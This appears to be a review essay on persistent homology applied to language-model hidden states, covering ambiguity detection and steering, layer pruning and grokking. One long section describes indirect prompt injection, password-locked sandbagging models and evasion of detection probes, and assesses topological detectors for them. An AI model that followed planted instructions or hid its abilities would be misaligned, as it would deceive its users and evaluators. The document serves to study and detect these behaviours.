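Suppose a seven-token question has edges of length 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 2, the normalised entropy is 0.82 and the top-five share is 11/12, or 0.92.

The other four features describe loops, including their normalised entropy and their lifetimes relative to the cloud's diameter. A logistic regression uses all seven features to predict whether the question is ill-posed, or which of the nine CLAMBER classes it belongs to. The researchers choose the layer using separate validation data and repeat the experiment with five random seeds.

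They tested eight open models from four families. The table shows the average macro-F1, in percent, with the H0 features alone and with all seven.

| Model | AmbigQA, H0 only | AmbigQA, all seven | CLAMBER, H0 only | CLAMBER, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.72 | 78.66 | 36.20 | 40.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.72 | 78.74 | 37.45 | 41.97 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.59 | 79.32 | 37.22 | 41.00 |
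| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.87 | 78.85 | 38.80 | 41.88 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 78.52 | 78.35 | 34.60 | 37.10 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.71 | 78.85 | 34.44 | 37.42 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 77.81 | 78.01 | 37.06 | 38.07 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 78.07 | 77.98 | 36.34 | 37.37 |
| Average | 78.63 | 78.60 | 36.51 | 39.44 |

Loops add nothing on AmbigQA, where the whole result comes from three summaries of spanning-tree edges. On CLAMBER, loops raise the average by 2.93 points and help with every model.

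### Comparison with neurons and linear probes

The main baseline is a probe that uses the values of seven neurons. It averages 75.51 on AmbigQA and beats TIPS on three of the eight models. On CLAMBER it averages 36.64, against 39.44 for TIPS. The three H0 features alone score 36.51 on CLAMBER, so TIPS's advantage over the baseline there depends on the loop features.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe the neuron method in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*. They average the hidden states of all the tokens in a question and train a linear probe on the result. They then rank the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe and train a second probe on only the top few. In two of their three models, a single neuron carried most of the signal.

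Their full linear probes are a stronger baseline for topology to beat. On Llama-3.1-8B, a full probe distinguished original AmbigQA questions from rewritten ones with 90.7% accuracy, while TIPS scores 78.7. Across the three models, the full probes were 90.7–95.3% accurate. The two papers use different samples of questions, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a 12-point gap. The barcode seems to discard much of the information that distinguishes the two versions.

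TIPS uses only seven numbers, so the fair comparison is arguably with seven neurons, but published results for such small probes differ widely. In an earlier version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reported that a five-neuron probe of Gemma-7B scored 61.6% on AmbigQA and 73.9% on SituatedQA, a similar set of questions whose answers depend on time or place. Zhang, Duan and colleagues report that one neuron in the same model exceeded 90% by the second layer. Differences in the data or implementation must explain the gap, and they matter more here than the three points separating TIPS from its baseline.

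TIPS does better when it combines features from every layer than when it uses only one, especially on CLAMBER. The earlier version used three H0 features from all layers and reached a macro-F1 of 62.1 on CLAMBER with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 40.7 for the current version. But the researchers also changed how they split the data, so the number of layers may not explain the whole drop.

### What the classifier recognises in CLAMBER

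TIPS's results on CLAMBER differ widely between classes, which the average does not show. TIPS finds 100% of the contradictory tasks in every model, 90.0–97.5% of the unclear references and 66.0–81.0% of the words with several meanings. It often confuses the four types of missing detail with each other and with other classes. It recognises only 26.7–33.3% of the well-posed questions, so it labels at least two-thirds of them as defective.

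This pattern could arise if the classifier partly recognises which dataset a question came from. The contradictory tasks consist of an instruction, labelled examples and a final sentence to sort, so a classifier could distinguish them from short search queries without detecting the contradiction. The four types of missing detail come from the same two sources, which would make them hard to tell apart by source. The well-posed questions come from all the sources and have no common format.

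The confusion between types of missing detail may also have a simpler cause, since a missing time and a missing place are similar problems. A better test would measure how well TIPS separates contradictory tasks from consistent ones with the same layout. CLAMBER contains suitable material because it includes well-posed versions of contradictory tasks, made by resolving the contradictions by hand.

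### The separation theorem

Jiang and colleagues support the method with a theorem showing that topological features can separate well-posed from ill-posed questions if the two kinds produce token clouds with suitably different geometry.

A simple example shows how geometry can produce such a separation. Suppose the six token states of every clear question lie in a line, one unit apart. All five H0 bars have length 1, so the normalised entropy is 1. Now suppose the six token states of every ambiguous question form two groups of three, with gaps of 0.1 inside each group and a gap of 5 between them. Four bars have length 0.1 and one has length 5, so the normalised entropy falls to 0.23. Any cut-off between 0.23 and 1 would classify every question correctly.

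The theorem assumes that real questions have this structure. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two meanings, but the mathematics doesn't imply that its tokens form two groups, or that adding "the country" would merge them. Only measurements of hidden states can establish that. TIPS mislabels about a fifth of AmbigQA questions, so any condition that guarantees correct classification must fail for many of them.

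### Could prompt length explain part of the result?

By my own calculation, the number of tokens in a question affects TIPS's features. If all T − 1 finite H0 bars of a question with T distinct token states were equally long, the five longest would make up 5/(T − 1) of the total length. This top-five share would be 0.63 for 9 tokens and 0.33 for 16. With six or fewer tokens, it is 1 whatever the geometry.

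Real bars are uneven, which weakens this relationship. Fixed text around the question would weaken it too. For example, if a chat template added 20 tokens to both prompts, the shares would be 0.18 and 0.14.

The mean lifetime can also depend on the number of tokens. Suppose one token lies 80 units from the others, and every other edge in the tree has length 1. The mean is 10.9 for 9 tokens but 6.3 for 16, because the long edge is averaged with more short ones. Normalised entropy is less sensitive to the number of tokens in the simplest case, where all bars are equal and it is always 1.

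These effects matter only if clear and ambiguous questions differ in length. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* reports that AmbigQA questions average 9.0 words, but neither that paper nor Min and colleagues give a separate average for the rewritten versions. Min and colleagues illustrate their types of ambiguity with six questions and 13 rewrites. By my count, eight rewrites are longer than the original and five are shorter, and the average rises from 9.8 words to 11.1. A question about the number of episodes in a television season grows from 9 words to 16 when it specifies whether to leave out a bonus episode. One about "the new family guy season" shrinks from 9 words to 8 when a season number replaces "the new".

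Six examples are far too few to estimate the difference across the dataset, but they show that length is an imperfect clue to ambiguity. Labelling the shorter version in each pair as ambiguous would be wrong for five of these 13 pairs. Min and colleagues also found that annotators commonly added years and other numbers, which often makes a question longer.

The difference in length between ambiguous and unambiguous questions is probably clearer in SituatedQA. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) explains that SituatedQA's creators made most of its geographic questions by removing references to a location, which normally makes the ambiguous version shorter. The earlier version of TIPS had a macro-F1 of 86.6–90.4 on SituatedQA and 77.8–79.5 on AmbigQA. Length could contribute to that gap, but SituatedQA also covers a narrower range of ambiguities, which may make them easier to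 detect.

Some of the AmbigQA results also fit a length effect. The earlier version tested each H0 feature separately, using all layers. The top-five share, the feature most directly linked to length, gave 77.9–78.8% accuracy on its own, close to the 79.7–81.1% for all three features together. Entropy, which does not depend on length when all bars are equal, gave only 64.5–68.5% on its own.

The current results also barely change from model to model. On AmbigQA, the averages range only from 77.98 to 79.32 across models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For most models, accuracy is also fairly stable across layers. If the features reflected how well a model understood a question, larger models would probably have some advantage. A property of the text, such as its length, would be much the same for every model and at every layer.

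Length is only one possible explanation for the result. Incorrect labels could limit every model's performance to a similar level, and rewritten questions differ from the originals in more than length. In Min and colleagues' examples, the original queries are mostly in lower case, while several rewrites capitalise names, such as "clay matthews", which becomes "Clay Matthews Jr." and "Clay Matthews III". Capital letters can change both the tokens and their hidden states, so a probe could detect that an annotator has edited a question without detecting that it is clear.

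Unpaired questions seem to be harder to classify. Min and colleagues trained a BERT-based classifier to decide from a question's text alone whether it was ambiguous. It was 67% accurate, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common class. BERT is much older and weaker than the models in TIPS, but the task is probably difficult for newer models too, because many of the ambiguities become apparent only after someone searches Wikipedia.

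Length could help the neuron baseline as well. Suppose a neuron has a value of 900 on the first token of every question and 0 on all the others. Its average is 100 in a 9-token question and about 56 in a 16-token question, so the average reveals the length even though the neuron follows the same pattern in every question. Zhang, Duan and colleagues found that the most informative neurons in each model were the same on AmbigQA and SituatedQA. They interpret this as a general ambiguity signal, but a length signal shared by both datasets could produce the same result.

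Jiang and colleagues report no length control for TIPS. Two easy checks would be to train the classifier on token count alone, or to use only pairs in which both versions have the same number of tokens. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows how to apply a similar control to unpaired prompts. Its two sets initially had median lengths of 248 and 113 characters, so length alone could have helped a probe separate them. The researchers divided the lengths into 30 ranges and sampled the same number of prompts from each set in each range, leaving 1,076 prompts per set.

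### Using topology to steer the answer

Jiang and colleagues also use the seven features to make a model more likely to ask for clarification. Their method is a form of activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs.

They start with training questions for which they already have the model's responses. One group contains questions where the model acknowledged the problem, and the other contains questions it answered directly. For a new question, TIPS finds the k questions in each group whose topological features are most similar. It averages the hidden states of the tokens in each retrieved question, then averages over the questions in each group. The steering vector is the difference:

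v = (average state of the acknowledged questions) − (average state of the directly answered questions).

At one layer, the method adds αv to the hidden state of every prompt token and of each new token as the model generates it, where α sets the strength. For example, if the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). With α = 2, a hidden state of (0.5, 0.5) becomes (4.5, −1.5).

Topology determines only which examples go into the averages. The steering vector is the difference between those average activations, and adding it isn't meant to produce a particular barcode. If the model then asks for clarification, this doesn't show that the question's topology caused it to. *Topological Steering* (2026) similarly uses persistent homology to help choose the examples and takes the difference between two averages as its steering vector.

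On AmbigQA, TIPS steering produced acceptable responses 55.60% of the time, compared with 22.27% for the baseline, with large spreads around both averages. GPT-4.1 judged the responses and counted a request for clarification or a refusal for lack of information as acceptable.

In one successful case, Llama-3.1-8B named a narrator for *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* before steering, but asked which version the user meant after steering. The judge also accepted a less impressive response to a question about the most common "type of type" in printing. The steered model said it was unfamiliar with the word "type" in this context, then asked whether the user meant the font or the printing process.

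The earlier version of the paper separated responses that identified the specific problem from generic ones, such as those that only said the question was unclear. It compared steering vectors built from topologically similar examples with vectors built from all the examples. The table gives the percentage of AmbigQA responses that were acceptable, then the percentage that were both acceptable and specific.

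| Model | All examples | Topologically similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 64.6 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 / 5.0 | 83.7 / 11.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.9 / 11.1 | 79.9 / 11.8 |

Topological selection increased the number of specific responses in all three models, though the gains for Gemma and Mistral were tiny. It reduced the number of acceptable responses in two of the three. Most acceptable responses were generic with either method. The judge in the current version does not distinguish generic responses from specific ones, so the 55.60% may include many responses that would not help a user rephrase the question.

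The earlier comparison also favoured topology. The researchers tried 15 values of α for both methods and seven values of k for topological selection, then reported the best results on the test questions. The topological method's best result therefore came from 105 combinations, compared with 15 for the other method.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues steered models on AmbigQA questions that the models had answered directly. Steering with an ordinary vector across all neurons produced clarifications or refusals 53.6–68.8% of the time, while changing only one to three neurons did so 13.2–52.0% of the time. Steering without topology can therefore reach rates similar to TIPS's 55.60%, but most of the models in TIPS were different, so we can't use these figures to rank the methods.

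### Needless questions

A model that always asked for clarification would get a perfect score on these steering tests, because every test question is ill-posed. Jiang and colleagues do not measure how often steering makes a model ask for clarification when the question is already clear, although their ethics statement acknowledges the risk. Lee and colleagues give an example of an unnecessary clarification, in which a user asks where the Colosseum is and has to explain whether they want the city or the country.

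The classification results suggest roughly how often this could happen if TIPS were used to decide when to steer. On AmbigQA, it flags 22.2–25.9% of the clear questions and 79.3–82.0% of the ambiguous ones. At rates of 24% and 80%, if 100 of 1,000 user questions were ambiguous, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 216, so almost three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. If 500 were ambiguous, it would correctly flag 400 and wrongly flag 120.

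Zhang, Duan and colleagues partly address this problem for their own method, which steers only when a classifier flags a question. They ran the classifier on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a mostly unambiguous trivia dataset, and it correctly left 88.7–98.5% of them unflagged, depending on the model and training data. They did not check how the model answers the flagged questions when steered. A direct test of TIPS could count how many of AmbigQA's rewritten questions the model answers correctly before steering, and how many of those it still answers correctly afterwards.

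## Can topology show that an input is an attack or that a model is hiding an ability?

A language model that reads emails or web pages for a user can mistake text inside them for instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting an instruction in such a document. Models can also hide abilities by performing below their real level, which is called sandbagging. A developer can deliberately produce sandbagging by training a model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password.

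Fay and colleagues use persistent homology to study prompt injection in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, and sandbagging in two models that they fine-tuned themselves. They conclude that prompt injection and sandbagging simplify the shape of a model's hidden states in a similar way. The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, after an earlier version called *Holes in Latent Space* (Fay, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

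### Clean and poisoned prompts

The prompt-injection data come from TaskTracker, a dataset and detection method that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Get my drift?*. Each input combines a user's task with a passage of text. In the poisoned inputs, the passage also contains an instruction the user did not give, such as a request for code or a harmful question. The researchers wrapped each input in a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, then recorded the final token's hidden state at every layer.

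At each of five layers, Fay and colleagues compare 64 clean and 64 poisoned clouds of 4,096 prompts, using the 41-number barcode summaries described earlier. At every layer, a logistic regression trained on 70% of the 128 summaries correctly labels all of the remaining 38 or so as clean or poisoned.

The researchers call the difference between the classes topological compression. Poisoned clouds usually have fewer loops, and those loops form later in the filtration and last longer. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, poisoned clouds had 155 fewer loops on average, and the loops formed 0.24 later and lasted 0.005 longer. H0 deaths also come later in poisoned clouds, which means that neighbouring prompts are further apart. The name is a little confusing, because the poisoned cloud is more spread out than the clean one, and only its variety of small features shrinks. The mean H0 death and the number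 of loops influenced the classifier most.

Stretching a cloud could explain the later deaths and longer loops, but not the drop in the number of loops and in their persistence entropy. That drop is therefore better evidence of a change in shape. Fay and colleagues also found that poisoned prompts typically had a higher average cosine distance in deeper layers, so longer hidden-state vectors can't explain all of the extra spread.

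The pattern does not hold at layer 1, where the differences in when loops form were tiny and varied in direction between models. It also does not hold at the last layer of Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, where poisoned clouds had 136 more loops than clean ones and the loops' lifetimes were more even.

Some of the spread may come from the variety of the planted instructions rather than from their being attacks. They vary a lot in topic and style, and they appear at the beginning, middle or end of the passage. A useful control would add equally varied but legitimate requests to the user's own task.

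It is also unclear whether the geometry reflects an attack's influence or only its presence. Fay and colleagues sorted poisoned prompts for a Llama model by whether the model executed, refused or ignored their instructions. They measured how evenly the variation among neighbouring prompts was spread over different directions. In the middle layers, executed and ignored attacks both scored higher than clean prompts, while refused attacks scored lower. If the measure tracked influence, ignored attacks should have looked more like clean text. Abdelnabi and colleagues similarly found that their detection scores were comparable whether or not the model carried out the instruction.

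### What perfect accuracy means here

The topological classifier labels whole clouds, not single prompts. The published paper compares it with linear classifiers trained on individual states from 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts. One is linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates the two class averages relative to the spread within each class.

| Layer | Discriminant analysis, one prompt | Logistic regression, one prompt | Topology, 4,096 prompts |
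|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Fay and colleagues write that the barcode summaries generally outperform the linear methods, particularly in early layers. But discriminant analysis, although its task is harder, made only about three errors on 600 individual test prompts at layer 1 and none at the other layers.

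Pooling thousands of prompts can make a score that barely separates attacks from clean prompts separate them almost perfectly. If a score is on average only 0.1 standard deviations higher for attacks than for clean prompts, its AUROC on single prompts is about 0.53. But averaging the score over 4,096 independent prompts makes its standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the same gap becomes 6.4 standard deviations and the AUROC exceeds 0.9999. The mean H0 death is also an average, taken over 4,095 bars, so pooling probably increases its AUROC in a similar way.

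A cloud-level classifier could still help a company notice a change in its traffic, but the poisoned clouds in this test consist entirely of attacks. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a sample of 4,096 would contain only about four attacks.

The researchers mainly aim to describe the geometry. In an earlier version of the paper, they called direct tests against linear probes "neither feasible nor meaningful" because the methods capture different aspects of a model. The published version includes the comparison but presents the two approaches as complementary. The researchers accept that linear probes also separate the classes with high accuracy, but argue that the probes don't explain how the classes differ geometrically. Topology doesn't need to be more accurate than linear probes to provide that description, but the geometric difference does need to come from the attacks. Whether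 it does depends on how the researchers built the two classes.

### Shared prompts and different passages

The researchers split the barcode summaries, not the prompts, into training and test sets, so most prompts in the test clouds also appear in training clouds. The 262,144 draws in each class come from only 31,134 prompts. By my calculation, each prompt appears in 8.4 clouds on average, and any two clouds of the same class share about 540 prompts. With 45 of the 64 clouds in the training set, more than 99% of the prompts in a test cloud would also appear in at least one training cloud. This overlap probably isn't the main reason for the perfect score. In a separate experiment on Mistral 7B, Fay and colleagues varied the size and number of the clouds and still got perfect classification in the later layers with 30 clouds of 100 prompts per class. At that size, only about 7 of the 100 prompts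 in a test cloud would also appear in the training clouds. Layer 1 needed more data.

The choice of passages is a bigger concern. According to the appendix of *Get my drift?*, the clean test inputs use passages from HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset whose examples typically contain several paragraphs. Of the 6,250 attack prompts, 6,000 went into passages from a different dataset, SQuAD, and only the 250 longest went into HotPotQA passages. The clean and poisoned clouds may therefore differ in passage length and style as well as in the presence of an attack. The exact mix is uncertain because a summary table in the same paper lists both datasets as sources for the test set.

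The amount of repetition may differ too. The SQuAD portion has only 1,204 instances, so each one appears in about five attack prompts on average. Prompts built on the same passage may lie close together, which would affect the H0 bars whatever else the prompts contain.

A simple check would be to compare clean SQuAD clouds with clean HotPotQA clouds. If the classifier separated them equally well, its success on attacks would be weak evidence that it detects attacks. Fay and colleagues compared clean prompts with other clean prompts in their analyses of spread and cosine distance, but they split one class at random. Both halves would have had the same mixture of sources, so this control can't reveal an effect of the source.

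The linear classifiers in their table have the same problem because they use the same data. The original TaskTracker probes are less affected. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained them only on SQuAD, with clean and poisoned versions of the same passage and task, so the probes could not learn to separate the two datasets.

### Models that underperform without a password

For the sandbagging experiment, Fay and colleagues used a language model to generate 3,347 questions about specialist scientific and security knowledge, keeping only those that the original models could answer. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on two versions of each question, one with a password and a correct answer, and one with no password and a wrong answer. They call the model "elicited" when the password is present and "locked" when it is absent. They then repeated the topological analysis on questions held out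 from training.

The classifier again separated Mistral's locked and elicited states perfectly, but the underlying differences don't match the prompt-injection results. The table shows how Mistral's loops change when a prompt contains an injected instruction, and when the fine-tuned model is locked instead of elicited. A positive birth value means that loops form later.

| Layer | Injection: change in loop birth | Injection: change in number of loops | Locked: change in loop birth | Locked: change in number of loops |
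|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | −4 | +0.005 | −27 |
| 8 | +0.03 | −119 | +0.19 | −14 |
| 16 | +0.24 | −155 | −0.04 | −11 |
| 24 | +0.57 | −154 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 32 | +14.7 | −166 | −14.6 | −9 |

At the last layer, loops form 14.7 later on average under injection but 14.6 earlier under locking. Their lifetimes also change in opposite directions. In four of the five layers, the classifier associates earlier H0 deaths with the locked state and later ones with poisoned prompts. Llama fits the claimed pattern better, since its locked state has fewer loops, and they form later, at all five layers. Because one model's results support the pattern and the other's largely contradict it, the evidence for a signature common to both kinds of attack is weak.

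Another problem is that every elicited prompt contains the password and no locked prompt does, so the two classes would differ in their text even if the model had no hidden ability. The researchers could separate the effect of the password from that of underperformance by running the original models on the same prompts, or by giving the fine-tuned models a wrong password. The classes are otherwise well matched because they use the same questions.

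The reported sample size is also hard to reconcile with the data. A cloud cannot contain 4,096 distinct questions when only 3,347 exist, and the held-out set must be smaller still. The clouds must either repeat questions or contain fewer points than stated. Repeated questions would add H0 bars of length zero, and every cloud would contain nearly the same questions.

Working with whole populations is less of a drawback for detecting sandbagging than for detecting attacks, because an evaluator can ask one model thousands of questions before making a single judgement about it. But an evaluator who suspects a hidden ability normally doesn't have the password, so they can observe only the locked state. A useful test would therefore compare locked models with ordinary models that really lack the ability, all without a password. It would need many models of each kind, with some kept out of training,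 because the classifier would have to recognise sandbagging in a model it had never seen.

### Barcodes from a single prompt

Fay and colleagues' neuron-level analysis is closer to what a detector of individual attacks would need, because it gives each prompt its own barcode. It treats each neuron as a point in a plane, with the neuron's values in two layers as coordinates. The researchers computed barcodes for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts in each of three models and compared the total lifetime of the loops.

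In Mistral's early layers, clean prompts had a higher total than poisoned ones. The ratio of the clean total to the poisoned total fell with depth, dropping below 1 near layer 12. It crossed 1 at about layer 15 or later in Llama 3 8B and never crossed 1 in Phi-3-mini. The researchers describe the crossing in Mistral as a phase shift in how information flows through the network, but the Phi-3-mini result suggests that the shift isn't general.

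Part of the effect comes from the magnitude of the activations. When the researchers rescaled each hidden state to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the difference between clean and poisoned prompts shrank and the trend across layers disappeared. The earlier version of the paper says this confirms that the differences reflect shape rather than magnitude. I think it suggests the opposite, since a trend that disappears when magnitude is removed probably depended on magnitude.

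Some difference remained after rescaling, and the shuffling control described earlier made it much smaller. The remaining difference was clear for layers one or three apart, but at ten layers apart the rescaled and shuffled results largely overlapped.

The researchers also looked for a way to choose layers without knowing which prompts were attacks. They pooled the clean and poisoned prompts and found the layers where total loop lifetime varied most. In each of the three models, four of the five layers with the highest variance were also among the five where clean and poisoned prompts differed most. But half of the pooled prompts were attacks. In ordinary traffic, most of the variance would come from harmless differences between prompts, so the method might choose different layers.

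These results are mostly averages over 1,000 prompts per class, which don't show how much the classes overlap. An AUROC for individual prompts that the classifier hasn't seen would show whether this kind of barcode can detect attacks.

### Unfamiliar attacks and matched text

Linear probes have already passed tests of this kind. Abdelnabi and colleagues built a probe that uses the change in the final token's hidden state after the model reads the passage. They trained it on harmless injected instructions, such as trivia questions, and tested it on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), harmful requests and coding tasks. At its best layer, the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all six models.

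They also made a harder test by putting the same questions in both classes. A poisoned passage might contain an instruction to name the capital of France, while the clean version includes the question and its answer as part of the text. The table shows the AUROC for Phi-3-mini, with layers numbered from 1.

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar attacks | 0.724 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
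| Matched questions | 0.618 | 0.577 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

At layer 8, the probe fell from nearly perfect to only slightly better than guessing. Its earlier success at that layer must have depended mostly on what the passages contained, not on whether the text was addressed to the model as an instruction. The later layers did distinguish text addressed to the model as an instruction from text that was not. Fay and colleagues say that their topological compression signature emerges early in the network, where a difference in content could easily produce it. They could test this by repeating their analysis on the matched passages.

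The linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.934 on about 13,000 private examples with longer documents, unusual encodings and subtler attacks. A commercial detector trained on similar data scored 0.959. Retraining the probe on that kind of data raised the probe's AUROC to 0.989.

More recent work also detects attacks from the hidden states of single inputs without topology. *SALLIE* (2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injections in both text and images, and one of its baselines is a logistic regression on the final token's state at a single layer. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares the size of hidden states for ordinary and jailbreak prompts at each layer. Both the logistic regression and the size of the hidden state would be low-compute baselines for a topological detector.

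Fay and colleagues examined one set of unfamiliar attacks, from a public competition in which some entrants tried to evade the TaskTracker probe. They compared these attacks with 100 clean emails that a language model had written and they had checked by hand. The attack cloud had fewer loops, but it also had fewer points. The median H0 death was higher for the attacks than for the clean emails (58.9 versus 56.1), in line with topological compression, but the mean was lower (51.7 versus 55.4). The researchers attribute the lower mean to a few attacks that lay very close together and argue that the median is more reliable. However, the mean was the most influential feature in their main classifier, and a lower value pushed its prediction towards "clean".

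## What does topology show about processing across layers and change during training?

Gardinazzi and colleagues use zigzag persistence, described earlier, to study how a language model rearranges a set of prompts from its first layer to its last. Other researchers compare barcodes from successive stages of training to see when the arrangement changes.

### Loops across layers

Gardinazzi and colleagues summarise their zigzag barcodes with two descriptors. Births' relative frequency measures how often new features appear at each layer, and inter-layer persistence measures how long features survive across layers.

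Suppose a six-layer model has ten loops. Four (a share of 0.4) appear in layer 1 and vanish before layer 2, four (0.4) appear in layer 2 and last through layer 5, and two (0.2) appear in layer 6. The model therefore rearranges the prompts at the beginning and the end, and mostly keeps their arrangement in between.

The researchers found roughly this pattern in Llama-3.1, OSS-20B and Phi-4 when the prompts were film reviews from the SST dataset. Early layers changed the arrangement rapidly, middle layers kept it stable, and the last layers reorganised it before the output. Their 2025 study of other models had counted four phases, so the broad pattern is better established than the number of phases or where they begin.

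A stable middle phase means that prompts keep many of the same neighbours. It doesn't show whether they are neighbours because they share a topic, a sentiment or just a similar length. It also doesn't show which reviews the model has understood, because the descriptors summarise the whole set.

### Removing layers where loops persist

If some layers barely rearrange the prompts, a model may be able to work without them. Layer pruning removes whole layers from a trained model to save memory and time. Gardinazzi and colleagues used zigzag persistence to choose which layers to remove, and in 2025 they reported results comparable to those of the best existing methods. In the 2026 study, they removed consecutive layers from regions of high persistence and found that the models maintained their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. OSS-20B was more sensitive to pruning but followed the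 same trend.

The benchmark is essential to this test because a layer can preserve every loop and still matter. For example, a layer might add the same vector to every prompt's hidden state. This would preserve all the distances between hidden states, and therefore every loop, but later layers might depend on that vector.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the idea to two models that accept images or video as well as text. They used the tokens of an input as points, instead of the final tokens of many prompts. They scored each layer by how far the features that appear there persist into other layers, then removed the layers with the highest scores. The table shows the percentage of the full model's performance retained after pruning, averaged over several benchmarks.

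| Pruning method | LLaVA-NeXT, 50% pruned | VideoLLaMA2, 60% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform pruning | 86.0 | 91.0 |
| LLM-Streamline (similarity of adjacent layers) | 87.4 | 86.5 |
| Topology without tracking across layers | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| TAMP (strongest rival) | 90.9 | 95.0 |
| Full zigzag method | 91.6 | 96.7 |

The zigzag method's reported margins over TAMP are small, but the paper's summary figures don't match its individual benchmark scores. Dividing each pruned score by the full model's score and averaging reproduces TAMP's 90.9 and 95.0 exactly. The same calculation gives 94.7 and 98.2 for the zigzag method. Either the method performs better than its summary figures indicate, or some of the benchmark scores are wrong.

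The model pruned by Zheng and colleagues may outperform the uniformly pruned one partly because it kept more of the network. It takes 60.3 milliseconds per input, compared with 54.8 for the uniformly pruned model. Computing the zigzag barcodes shouldn't cause this difference, because it is done before deployment.

The choice of layers was fairly robust. With only a random quarter of the visual tokens, the method still chose about 91% of the same layers. These results suggest that zigzag persistence can find layers a model can do without, but they don't show that the loops themselves matter to the computation.

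### Early work on holes during training

Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, studied how the topology of single sentences changes as a language model learns. They treated the token states of each sentence as a point cloud and computed a score called perforation:

φ = b₁ log 2 + b₂ log 3 + b₃ log 5 + …

Here b₁ is the number of loops, b₂ the number of enclosed cavities, and so on, with each dimension weighted by the logarithm of the next prime. A sentence with three loops and one cavity has a perforation of 3 log 2 + log 3, or 3.18. Because the weights are logarithms of different primes, no two combinations of counts give the same score. But the score doesn't account for lifetimes, so a tiny hole counts as much as a large one in the same dimension.

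The researchers first measured perforation in LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. In models trained on English, German and Japanese, the perforation of the hidden states rose from near zero to the mid-teens over about 20 passes through the training data. It stayed near zero in models trained on randomly chosen words. In transformers, perforation fell early in training and remained below about 2, even on real text.

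Fitz and colleagues suggest that transformers form simpler shapes because their layers are fully connected. To test this further, they trained convolutional models, which have sparser connections. Perforation in the middle layers of these models settled between 3 and 6. This fits their explanation, but the three kinds of network differ in many other ways.

### A loop that appears when a network generalises

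A loop is easier to interpret when the task itself has a circular structure. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. With p = 197, for example, 150 + 100 gives 53. The numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 196 is followed by 0.

Networks trained on such tasks often show grokking, in which they first memorise the training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. Tang and colleagues trained on 20–30% of all possible pairs of numbers and tested on the rest. A two-layer transformer generalised after about 15,000–20,000 training steps when trained on 30% of the pairs, and after 35,000–45,000 when trained on 20%.

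Their main point cloud consists of the rows of the network's embedding matrix, with one learned vector for each number from 0 to p − 1. These vectors are weights, so they don't depend on a particular addition problem. The transformer's longest H1 lifetime stayed at around 0.075–0.08 during memorisation, then rose sharply as the network generalised and settled at 0.20–0.25. A plain feed-forward network showed a similar rise, from about 0.08 to 0.29–0.35.

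Total H1 lifetime also rose in the transformer, from about 20 to 30–50, but this number is harder to interpret. If no loop has a lifetime above 0.08, a total of 20 requires at least 250 loops, so the total before generalisation comes from many short-lived loops. In the deeper layers of the feed-forward network, total lifetime usually fell as test accuracy rose, so the lifetime of the longest-lived loop is the more consistent sign of generalisation.

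The loop did not predict generalisation in advance. In the transformer, accuracy changed about 1,000 steps (two saved checkpoints) before topology did. Tang and colleagues suggest that the network first finds a working solution and then reorganises its representation. In the feed-forward network, both changed at roughly the same time, so this order is not a general rule.

Topological measurements might still detect other kinds of change early. *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (Kalinowski, 2026) combines several measurements into an index of representational collapse, in which a network's hidden states lose much of their variety. Kalinowski reports that the index gives an early warning during the fine-tuning of language models, because collapse can begin long before performance drops.

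Tang and colleagues also tested whether the loop would appear without generalisation by randomly permuting some of the training labels, which makes the rule harder to learn. The transformer still generalised with up to 10% of labels permuted, but not with 20% or more, and the loop weakened as generalisation failed. The rank correlation between the longest loop and test accuracy was 0.77 with correct labels and 0.08 with 20% permuted. Part of that drop occurs because an accuracy that hardly changes can't correlate strongly with anything, so the weakening of the loop is better evidence that it is linked to generalisation.

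For contrast, the researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, which have no obvious circular order. The longest loop grew slowly, without a sharp transition, and no single loop became dominant. The signature therefore seems to depend on the structure of the task, so the absence of a loop does not show that a network has failed to generalise.

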